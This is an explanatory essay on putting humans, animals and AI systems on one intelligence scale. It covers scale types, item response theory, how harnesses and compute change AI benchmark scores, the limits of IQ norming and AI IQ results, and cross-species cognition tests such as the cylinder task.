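# Measuring and ranking non-human intelligences across a wide and changing range

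## What it means to put different minds on one scale

Psychologists built intelligence tests to compare people with each other. Animal researchers have their own tests, many of which suit only one or a few species, and AI developers have benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Universal psychometrics is the attempt to measure people, animals and AI systems within one discipline. In the *Preface* to *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) says the field covers any interactive system, whether biological, artificial or a mixture, and whether one individual or many acting together. He notes that humans have so far been the prominent yardstick.

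A crow, a chess engine (a program that only plays chess), a language model (an AI system that learned from text and answers in text) and a person have very different abilities. The engine will beat the person at chess but can't do anything the crow does. The language model can explain how crows find food but has never had to find food itself. Anyone who wants to put all four on one scale has to decide which tasks to set, how to present them to both a bird and a program, and what conclusions the results would support.

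*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposes keeping the task identical for every subject and changing only the interface. A program might receive a puzzle as a string of characters, a person as a picture, and a bird as a row of cups with a peanut under one of them. A fair interface neither adds nor hides information about the task. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would have the tester look for a way to pose the problem and record a score even in hopeless cases, such as their example of giving a sudoku to a flea.

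The *capability range* of a set of minds is the distance between its weakest and strongest members on some stated ability. But people use "range" for three different distances. The first is the spread within one population, such as the gap between a weak and a strong human chess player. The second is the distance between kinds of mind, such as the typical crow and the typical person. The third is movement over time, which matters little for crows but a great deal for language models, because the *frontier* (the strongest AI systems at a given date) can shift within months.

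Why might a scale that works tolerably among people fail when it also has to cover a crow, a chess engine and next year's language model? What would a method need to cover all of them, with scores that keep the same meaning as some of them improve?

### What the numbers allow

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from a dispute over whether human sensations can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on the question, and its members ended up disagreeing about what measurement was. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before.

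An *ordinal scale* survives any change that preserves order. The hardness of minerals is his example. An *interval scale*, such as temperature in Celsius, survives only multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of a constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. Differences carry meaning on it, but the zero is a convention. A *ratio scale*, such as length, survives only multiplication, and there "twice as much" makes sense. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels, like those on football shirts.)

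Suppose, purely for illustration, that some test gives the crow 10, the person 20 and the language model 28.

| Version of the scores | Crow | Person | Language model | Person's score divided by crow's | Gap from crow to person, then person to language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 10 | 20 | 28 | 2 | 10, then 8 |
| Squared | 100 | 400 | 784 | 4 | 300, then 384 |
| Times 1.8, plus 32 | 50 | 68 | 82.4 | 1.36 | 18, then 14.4 |

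Squaring the scores preserves the ranking, but it turns "twice as intelligent as the crow" into "four times" and reverses which of the two gaps is larger. If the test established only an order, the squared scores represent its findings just as well as the originals, and "twice as intelligent" resulted only from the choice of numbers. The Fahrenheit-style change in the last row also alters the ratio between the scores, but the first gap is still 1.25 times the second.

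Stevens placed intelligence tests among ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which summarises his 1959 classification, lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores (distances from a group's average, the idea behind IQ) as interval, with a question mark. He wrote that averaging ordinal scores is strictly improper but often fruitful, and that the averages mislead to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to using Stevens's typology to guide the design of statistical software, and hold that this use ignores both early criticisms and decades of developments in data analysis. Their dispute is about which statistics an analyst may compute, so it doesn't justify a claim about ratios that no longer holds when the scale is renumbered.

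Stevens said that psychologists rarely need a true zero, because the human attributes they measure are usually present in an amount that is large compared with how much people vary. Everyday temperatures also vary little compared with their distance from absolute zero. This seems a fair reason to do without a true zero when measuring only people. If the set also includes a crow or a flea, the variation may no longer be small compared with the level, and then the missing zero matters.

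### Compared with whom, or with what

A score also needs a reference point. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article by the education researcher James Popham, explains the options with a spelling test. A class has spent the year on 250 hard words, and a pupil spells 90% of a representative sample correctly. On a *criterion-referenced* reading, the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list, regardless of how others do. A *norm-referenced* reading compares the pupil with a reference group, and the same 90% could put the pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on the group. Popham insists that these labels apply to the reading of a score, so one test can support both.

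The distinction arose because ranking stopped being useful. Robert Glaser, who introduced the criterion-referenced idea in 1963, had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War by comparing them with earlier trainees. Later he worked with teaching materials so effective that nearly every student scored close to the top, which made comparing their scores uninformative.

Norm-referencing against people fails for the crow and the chess engine, because the crow would score below the whole reference group on many tasks and the engine would score above it at chess. Criterion-referenced scores are easier to apply across different minds, but somebody has to choose the tasks. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez imagines a test for people and pigeons. Mathematics and spatial reasoning might suit both, but pigeons are better at mapping and navigating, so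 it is unclear whether to include navigation as well. Each new species raises the same question about its own speciality, and Gamez expects such a test to end up as an ad hoc collection of tasks.

A test can also distinguish between minds only within a limited range of ability. Everyone below its *floor* gets the same lowest score, and everyone above its *ceiling* gets the same highest score. Gamez gives the example of the board game Go. It would be as trivial for machines that had worked out all its possibilities as noughts and crosses is for people, so it could no longer be used to rank those machines.

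During 2026, AI systems' scores on one test rose from near the minimum to near the maximum. The test, ARC-AGI-3 from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, and scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a score of 0.4% for the company's model GPT-5.5, so low that a much weaker model would have scored almost the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a later model's scores at six settings of reasoning effort, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it can remember between steps. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, so the spread shrank from 45 points to about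 three. Better memory may even out the differences between settings, but nobody can tell from scores this close to the maximum.

### The item response model

Floors and ceilings come from a mismatch between ability and difficulty, and the item response model gives that mismatch an exact form. It states the chance that a test-taker solves a given task, or item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises around the point where ability equals difficulty. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks of safe and truthful behaviour. Because abilities and difficulties lie on the same scale, the method can compare test-takers who answered different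 items, which raw percentages don't allow.

A test-taker at θ = 3 has a 50% chance of solving an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 3. The chance is 88% at θ = 5 and 12% at θ = 1. A much stronger test-taker at θ = 9 fails about one such item in 400, and one at θ = 15 fails about one in 160,000. Both will probably get full marks on a test of a hundred such items, although they are three times as far apart as θ = 3 and θ = 5. The item's information about a test-taker is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of solving it. This is 0.25 at θ = 3 and about 0.0025 at θ = 9, so a tester would need roughly a hundred times as many items of this difficulty to place the test-taker at θ = 9 as precisely as the one at θ = 3.

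Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) accounts for this with a common extension, P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where c is the success rate of a minimally capable model and P stays above c however low θ goes.

The zero and unit of the θ scale are both conventions. Adding 10 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves all the chances of success unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. A given difference in θ multiplies the odds of success on a given item by a fixed factor, so θ is an interval scale for anyone who accepts the curve. But one could replace θ and b with their exponentials, rewrite the formula to match, and predict every answer exactly as before, with quite different gaps between the test-takers. The model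 also doesn't justify calling one test-taker "twice as intelligent" as another.

Fitting the curve also requires enough test-takers of the right kind. Human datasets tend to cover thousands of people. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into halves and fitted each half separately, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark, and 38% on another. Extra statistical assumptions raised the figures to 68% and 76%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about calibrating items on tens or hundreds of models. An item that everyone passes, or everyone fails, also has no finite difficulty estimate. This is a serious problem when the capability range is wide, because an item that separates one crow from another may well be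 one that every person passes.

### What counts as one test-taker

When a crow is tested, the subject is clearly one bird, but the boundary is less clear for a person. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo count a person with pen and paper, or with an internet connection, as a hybrid subject, and they point out that a swarm may have intelligence that none of its members has. With software, the tester has to decide what to count as part of the subject, and the score can depend heavily on that decision.

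A model's score depends partly on the tools and memory it is given. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in another, Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers routinely present as meaningful advances in models. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and by summarising long histories where the official harness cut them off. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48%, so the choice of settings determines whether the model looks far behind people or fairly close to them.

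It is easy to compare scores that were measured in different ways. One widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the two figures came from different harnesses and admits that TNW itself had published the comparison. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%.

A model's score also depends on its reasoning budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let frontier models process ten to a thousand times as much text per attempt as benchmarks typically permit. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, scores kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a tight limit may hide some of the progress between generations.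 But more reasoning effort doesn't always raise scores. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to none and 17.5% with it set to low.

A model's score also depends on how many copies of it are run. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a machine-learning task scored out of 100. A single copy averaged 52.1, the best of ten independent copies averaged 69.1, and a team of ten that shared notes on a forum averaged 79.0. Picking the best attempt was easy because a program could check every attempt on the study's tasks, but it wouldn't be easy for an essay. Adding copies doesn't always help. On all four tasks where the researchers tried very large teams, the average score fell between 64 copies and 100.

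Proposals differ on which configuration should go on the scale. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which suits a comparison between models. OpenAI recommends the settings that its products use, which suits a forecast of what customers will see. McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report a curve of scores against computation and compare generations at equal amounts of computation. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's formal definition takes the subject's best score over all the configurations of timing and resolution that a tester could offer. They concede that a tester can never be sure of having found the best configuration, and that with some animals the search may take decades. Under their definition, any score from a finite search is therefore a lower bound, whether the subject is a crow or a language model.

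## How IQ scores are made and why they fail outside the human population

An IQ score is a person's rank among other people, expressed as a number. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) explains that the word "quotient" comes from an older method, which divided a child's estimated mental age by the child's biological age. A six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old had a quotient of 1.5, or 150 after multiplication by 100. This method makes little sense for adults, because a forty-year-old who performed like a typical sixty-year-old would also score 150 without being exceptionally intelligent. Modern tests instead compare people with others of about the same age.

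### From right answers to an IQ

A test publisher starts by giving the test to a norming sample, a large group chosen to resemble the population. Suppose 2,000 people take a test of 60 questions and one of them gets 44 right. That raw score means little by itself, because the questions might be easy or hard. The publisher therefore compares it with the other scores and finds that it is higher than 1,683 of them, or about 84% of the sample.

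The next step turns the rank into a position on the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that human height roughly follows. The point with 84% of the curve to its left lies one standard deviation above the average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.) The number of standard deviations above or below the average is called z, and the score is then

IQ = 100 + 15z

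so 44 right answers become an IQ of 115. Someone in the exact middle of the sample has z = 0 and an IQ of 100.

Commercial tests do this kind of conversion for several types of task. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* describes the most widely used one, the third edition of the Wechsler adult test, which combines six verbal and five nonverbal subtests into an overall IQ. Publishers have to repeat the norming from time to time, partly because human raw scores rose over the decades. On newer norms, the same number of right answers earns a lower IQ.

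The bell shape of IQ scores comes from the conversion. If the publisher squared every raw score before starting, each person would keep the same rank and therefore the same IQ. The conversion uses only the order of the scores in the sample and takes the spacing from the normal curve. About 34% of people have IQs between 100 and 115, and about 0.13% have IQs between 145 and 160. Both ranges span 15 points, but the procedure doesn't show that they cover equal amounts of ability, so Stevens had good reason for his question mark over standard scores.

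### Where the tail runs out

Inverting the same formula gives the share of people at or above any IQ: 1 − Φ((IQ − 100)/15), where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z.

| IQ | z | One person in | Expected in a sample of 2,000 | Expected among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 6.3 | 317 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 44 | 46 | 182 million |
| 145 | 3 | 741 | 2.7 | 10.8 million |
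| 160 | 4 | 31,600 | 0.06 | 253,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 3.5 million | 0.0006 | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 billion | 0.000002 | 8 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 8.3 billion | 0.0000002 | 1 |

A sample of 2,000 should contain two or three people at 145 or above and will probably contain nobody at 160. A publisher who prints a score of 160 is therefore assuming that the curve holds well beyond the people in the sample. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a commentator's collection of AI test results, puts the limit of reliable measurement at about 155, even with the extended Wechsler scores.

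Above an IQ of about 195, there are no more people to count. The formula still gives a rarity for an IQ of 210, about one person in 9 trillion, but no human population is that large. An IQ of 300 or 3000 would therefore need a different definition.

### No population of machines

Norming a test on machines would require choosing which machines to average over, and Insa Cabrera finds it unclear how to choose them. He points out that psychologists derive their norms from members of one species at a given stage of development, such as children of a certain age, while AI systems have neither a species nor a homogeneous sample. The sample might include every chess program ever written, or only the language models currently on sale. A model that runs in a million copies might count once or a million times. Each choice would give a score of 100 a different meaning, and new releases would shift the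 average within months.

The alternative is to keep the human norms and ask how rare a person who matched the machine would be. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* does this for mathematics, using contests in place of an IQ test. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, and six young people a year make the American team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is one in 680,000, which corresponds to a "Math-IQ" of 170 on a normal curve. An American gets a perfect score at the Olympiad about once every two years, which corresponds to 177. The essay claims that AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026 and assigns them a Math-IQ of at least 177.

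The arithmetic is correct, but the contest's rules set the number of places at six for every country. In a country with a tenth as many births, the same place on the team would convert to a "Math-IQ" of about 163, seven points lower. The calculation also treats everyone who never entered a mathematics contest as less able than those who did. At best, it measures how unusual a performance would be for a person, so two systems that both outperform every living human would share the top rank even if one were far more capable than the other. The same would happen to two chess engines if their only opponents were people.

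AI IQ, a website launched in 2026, assigns estimated IQs to more than 50 language models without giving them IQ tests, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*. It bases the estimates on AI benchmarks and plots them on a standard bell curve. Few of those benchmarks have been given to a representative sample of people, so someone has to decide which benchmark result corresponds to which IQ. Some business users welcomed charts they could read at a glance, while critics called the framework misleading. The critics seem to have the better case, because without a human sample there is no rank to convert into an IQ.

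### The ceiling and the order of difficulty

Most reports of AI systems' IQs use a free online test of 35 visual pattern puzzles from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In 2024 OpenAI's model o1 solved 25 of them, which The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported as better than nine out of ten people. That leaves only ten puzzles to separate everyone in the top tenth, whose IQs start at about 119. Each extra right answer must therefore add several IQ points, and no one can score higher than 35 right answers allow. A publisher could raise that limit by adding harder puzzles, but would then need to test a much larger sample of people to measure how few can solve them.

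A harder test would still use a raw score to summarize what someone can solve. This works tolerably well among people, because nearly everyone who can solve the hard puzzles can also solve the ones most people find easy. The item response model assumes this pattern by giving each puzzle a single difficulty for all test-takers.

Suppose a test has 30 questions, arranged from easiest to hardest by how many people solve them. A person gets the first 20 right and the last ten wrong. A program also gets 20 right, but it misses five of the ten easiest and solves 15 of the other 20. Both receive the same IQ. If the publisher drops the ten easiest questions, the person has 10 right out of 20 and the program has 15. If the publisher adds ten more easy ones instead, the person will probably score higher. Their ranking depends on the mixture of questions, and human data can't show which mixture is fair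 to both.

Current AI systems do make mistakes of this kind. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of simple questions. It tests whether a model still answers correctly when the tester repeats a question or changes it slightly, and even the strongest models still make mistakes. An IQ test contains few questions that nearly all adults can answer, because such questions do little to separate adults from each other, so it is poorly suited to finding failures that hardly any person would share.

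### From a test score to general ability

IQ tests are useful because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so an hour of testing lets the tester guess at many abilities the test didn't measure. This tendency was found in humans, and Sanghi and Dowe showed in 2003 that it can easily fail for software.

*A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* described a program of about 960 lines. It recognised some common types of question, such as number series, and ran a short routine for each. It scored within the ordinary human range on several published tests but did much worse on others. Unlike a person with the same scores, it couldn't hold a conversation or learn a new game.

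Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey of proposed tests, that someone testing a person, or even an ape, can safely assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of specialised algorithms for common IQ questions. This assumption can fail for a computer, which could consist entirely of such algorithms and might earn a respectable IQ while being next to useless at anything outside the test.

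Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, also writing in 2003, nevertheless wanted to build AI around such tests. Under their approach, "psychometric AI", an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all established and validated tests of human intelligence. This partly addresses the problem posed by Sanghi and Dowe's program, since a handful of routines for number series won't excel at every test. Bringsjord and Schimanski later widened the requirement to include artistic and literary creativity and mechanical ability. Legg and Hutter report that the pair aimed to build robots that could do well on the Wechsler test and on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern.

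Using a wide range of tests makes cheating more laborious, but a programmer can keep adding routines as long as the list of tests is known. Legg and Hutter object that if the list is open-ended, someone must still decide which tests to include, which is the problem psychometric AI was supposed to solve.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave a fuller answer in their 2012 paper, *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet*. The psychologist Douglas Detterman had challenged AI researchers to try their systems on IQ tests instead of on feats such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that the thinking behind IQ tests was a better guide than any single feat, and more practical than asking whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. But simple programs had already passed some of these tests. They warned that the challenge might amount to a sophisticated CAPTCHA,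 a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. Insa Cabrera describes how programmers write software to solve each new version of a CAPTCHA, and the designers then have to replace it.

They preferred tests with a mathematical definition of what they measure, so that a question's difficulty doesn't depend on how many people get it wrong. They also argued that some principles of IQ testing would need revision for machines, because the usual assumptions about the test-takers and their distribution no longer hold. A year later, *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) similarly called IQ tests too anthropomorphic and limited for the growing variety of bots, robots and human-machine hybrids.

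This argument is somewhat weaker now that language models exist. Sanghi and Dowe's program was useless outside its tests, whereas a current model that solves pattern puzzles can also write software and summarise a contract. But the evidence for this breadth is the model's performance on those other tasks. The IQ score adds little, because a narrow program could have earned the same score.

### What AI systems score now

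The best-known series of results comes from the journalist Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI. A copy of his first ranking, *AIs ranked by IQ*, dates from March 2024. He could not score GPT-4 on the picture puzzles, but it reached an IQ of 85 when he described them in words. Anthropic's Claude 3, released while he was writing, became the first model in his ranking to pass 100. Lott also simulated a million test-takers who guessed at random and reported how often each model beat them. This is a sensible check near the bottom of the scale, where a few lucky guesses can look like ability.

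Scores on the Norwegian test then rose quickly. OpenAI's o3 reached 136 in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. A year later, Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* listed xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 145. In the same month, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 150. This five-point difference between reports is as large as many of the gaps between rival models in the ranking.

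One reason to distrust these figures is that the test is online, so a model's developers may have trained it on text that contains the questions or answers, as TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* explains. Memorising the answers would raise a person's score too, but few people do so, and the human norms assume that the puzzles are new to the test-taker. Lott therefore wrote a second set of questions in 2024 and kept it off the internet. On this offline test o3 scored 116, 20 points below its public result of 136. About one person in seven scores 116 or higher, compared with about one in 120 who scores 136 or higher.

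Leaked questions are the obvious explanation for a gap this large, though the offline test also has different and reportedly harder puzzles. Leaks may also have affected a broader ranking of models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it used private questions or held-out answers, the best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. The company replaced several of the index's tests at the same time, so leaks may explain only part of the change.

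The best models' offline scores have also risen, by an informal estimate from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026. In July 2026, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported 136 for several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the first models to pass 130 on these questions. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 130, and others scored between 117 and 123. Since the questions are unpublished, the rise is decent evidence that models have become better at this kind of puzzle. Reading 136 as "more intelligent than 99% of people" requires a further inference from score to intelligence, which works for humans but failed for Sanghi and Dowe's program.

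The testing procedure also differs from the one used for people. Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) reports that models able to process images receive the original puzzles, while the others receive descriptions in words. If a model refuses to answer, the tester may ask the same question up to ten times and count the latest reply. CryptoSlate adds that o3's published score was a rolling average over seven runs. The format matters most, as the April 2026 results in Ekonomim's list show for models that took the public test in both images and words.

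| Model | Puzzles described in words | Puzzles shown as images | Change with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 | +72 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 | +6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 | −9 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 | −12 |
| Claude-4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 | −12 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 | −27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 | −31 |
| Claude-4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 | −48 |

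Six of the eight models did better when the shapes were described in words. A description such as "a black circle inside a square" identifies shapes that a person must find by looking, so it violates the requirement that an interface add no information about the task. Claude-4.6 Opus would rank among the top few per cent of people on one version and in the bottom eighth on the other.

GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73 is stranger. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 Pro the same 73 on the public test and 130 on the offline one. Leaked questions can't explain this gap, because they would raise the public score. A technical fault or a mix-up between the two models seems more likely than a real weakness of that size, but we can't tell from a single total.

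AI models' skills are also uneven across mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Its scores look like IQs but are on a different scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, and its mathematics score of 170 is a record. Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) similarly complains that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. An IQ test would miss that weakness because its pattern puzzles have clear instructions and one right answer.

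## Comparing animal species and hypothetical extraterrestrial minds

Psychologists who compare species have never had a common reference population to norm their tests on, so they give different animals the same problems and see which ones solve them. Darwin's theory led early researchers to expect some continuity between animal and human minds. Many hoped to find the stages through which human intelligence had passed in living animals, which assumes that species form a series from lower to higher.

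### The ladder and the tree

In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman and his colleagues tested goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of problem. In one, serial reversal, an animal learns which of two options gives food, and the tester then repeatedly switches which one does. Rats got better at adjusting to the switches, while goldfish at first seemed not to. Bitterman classed every species' performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". As Macphail (1987) recounts in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, turtles were ratlike when the options differed in position and fishlike when they differed in appearance. Bitterman concluded that new abilities appear earlier in spatial problems than in visual ones "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

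William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that animal species don't form a single ascending scale. The idea of such a scale goes back to Aristotle, and Darwin's theory replaced it with a tree on which every living species sits at the tip of a branch. The goldfish and rat lineages have been evolving for equally long since their last common ancestor, so the goldfish isn't an early version of the rat. Hodos and Campbell added that comparing species as distantly related as Bitterman's can't show how intelligence evolved, because they don't belong to one line of descent.

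Their objection rules out ranking species by their place on the tree of life, but not by what they can do. Macphail accepts the objection and still thinks it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems. Treating the less successful species as an earlier stage of the other would also require assuming that every lineage gains the same mental abilities in the same order. *Anangenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, a reply to Campbell and Hodos, defends a modified ladder on which growing complexity indicates evolutionary progress. Even if animals can be ranked by complexity, a tester would still have to show that the more complex ones solve more problems.

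### Why a failed test proves little

Suppose a rat solves a problem and a goldfish doesn't. The goldfish may be less able, or it may care less about the reward, see the apparatus badly or have the wrong body for the response. Macphail calls such factors contextual variables, and a tester can't simply equalise them, because it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish is as hungry as a rat. In the item response model, the same problem may have a higher difficulty b for the goldfish, and a low success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish a higher b from a lower ability θ.

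Bitterman's remedy was to repeat the experiment under many conditions, such as several levels of hunger. If one species fails at every level and the other succeeds across a wide range, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. This takes so long that researchers have rarely done it.

One of Bitterman's own claims shows how a conclusion drawn from an animal's failure can be overturned. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed abruptly when the reward fell to 16, and ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms didn't slow down when the reward fell to four. Bitterman inferred that the rats were disappointed and that fish, unlike rats, form no expectations, by which he meant learned links between one stimulus and another.

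He later found such links in goldfish. The fish first learned to nose a target that showed a line on a coloured background, such as a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. Next they learned that only one of the colours, shown without lines, brought food. Finally they had to learn which of the two lines brought food. They learned this faster when the rewarded line had earlier appeared with the rewarded colour, so they must have linked the two. Meanwhile other researchers found that rats don't always slow down as the first experiment would suggest. For instance, they don't slow down in a runway when a weaker sugar solution replaces a stronger one.

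Macphail points out that however well chimpanzees do on a task, their success doesn't show that they are superior to pigeons until somebody has tried hard to get pigeons to do it. Some researchers who tried reported that pigeons solved a version of the famous problem in which a chimpanzee stands on a box to reach a banana. Critics replied that the pigeon version differed from the original. That is a fair objection to the claim that pigeons solved the same problem, but it doesn't show that they would fail the original.

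### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail surveyed experiments on vertebrates in 1982 and concluded that none had demonstrated a difference in intellect, in kind or degree, between non-human species. He proposed treating this as the null hypothesis, to be assumed until evidence overturns it. He attributed human superiority to an inborn capacity to acquire language. All other vertebrates might solve problems largely by forming associations between events, which helps them detect causes, a useful ability in every habitat.

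Macphail's *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985) considers two other explanations for the failure to find differences in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. Psychologists might have explained away real differences by exaggerating the role of contextual variables. Or learning might consist of separate adaptations to each species' way of life, which would make the comparisons meaningless. Macphail found neither explanation convincing. He argued against the second that many species learn arbitrary laboratory tasks unlike anything in their natural habitat, which suggests that they have some general means of learning.

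The null hypothesis is a useful warning against hasty rankings, but it is much weaker as a claim that goldfish and chimpanzees are equally intelligent. Experiments that find no difference may be too crude to detect one. The claim is also hard to refute, since a defender can always suggest one more contextual variable to explain an apparent difference.

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) reviews the later evidence and accepts the half of the hypothesis that denies differences of kind among non-human vertebrates. It argues that species do differ in degree, mainly in how far a tester must account for contextual variables. A species that solves a problem under almost any conditions would then rank above one that needs exactly the right reward and apparatus. This makes sensitivity to test conditions part of the measurement, but a tester might need fewer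 adjustments for a monkey than for a fish simply because monkeys see and handle things much as people do.

### Self-control in 36 species

The largest attempt to give many species the same tests was *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), in which MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 mammals and birds from 36 species on one or both of two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The tester then switched to a transparent tube for ten trials, and the animal had to reach an open end without first bumping into the wall in front of the food. In the A-not-B task, the animal found food in container A three times, watched the tester move the food to container B, and had one chance to choose the correct container.

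Among the 23 species that took both tests, scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.53 after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Absolute brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the differences between species on the cylinder task and on the average of the two tests. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3% of the differences in the average score.

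Larger brains went with higher A-not-B scores only when the researchers left out the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain and the lowest score. Among primates, a varied diet was an even better predictor than brain volume. The two together accounted for 80% of the differences in the average score.

For *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The table shows the birds' results beside some of the 2014 scores.

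| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97.0% | 5.2 |
| Bonobo | 95.0% | 341.3 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92.0% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80.0% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

The jackdaws scored slightly higher than the gorillas, although jackdaw brains are about 94 times smaller. Among birds alone, larger brains still went with higher scores, so brain volume may predict scores fairly well within a group of related animals but poorly across groups. Ravens and chimpanzees both got the maximum score on the task, so their tie doesn't show that they have equal self-control.

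It is also unclear what the cylinder task measures. In the 2014 study, zebra finches, two species of sparrow and orange-winged amazons (a kind of parrot) improved over their ten trials, so Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that these birds were still learning about the apparatus. The crows and ravens that Kabadayi's team tested had been familiar with transparent surfaces since they were young. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect inexperience with transparent barriers, which is another contextual variable.

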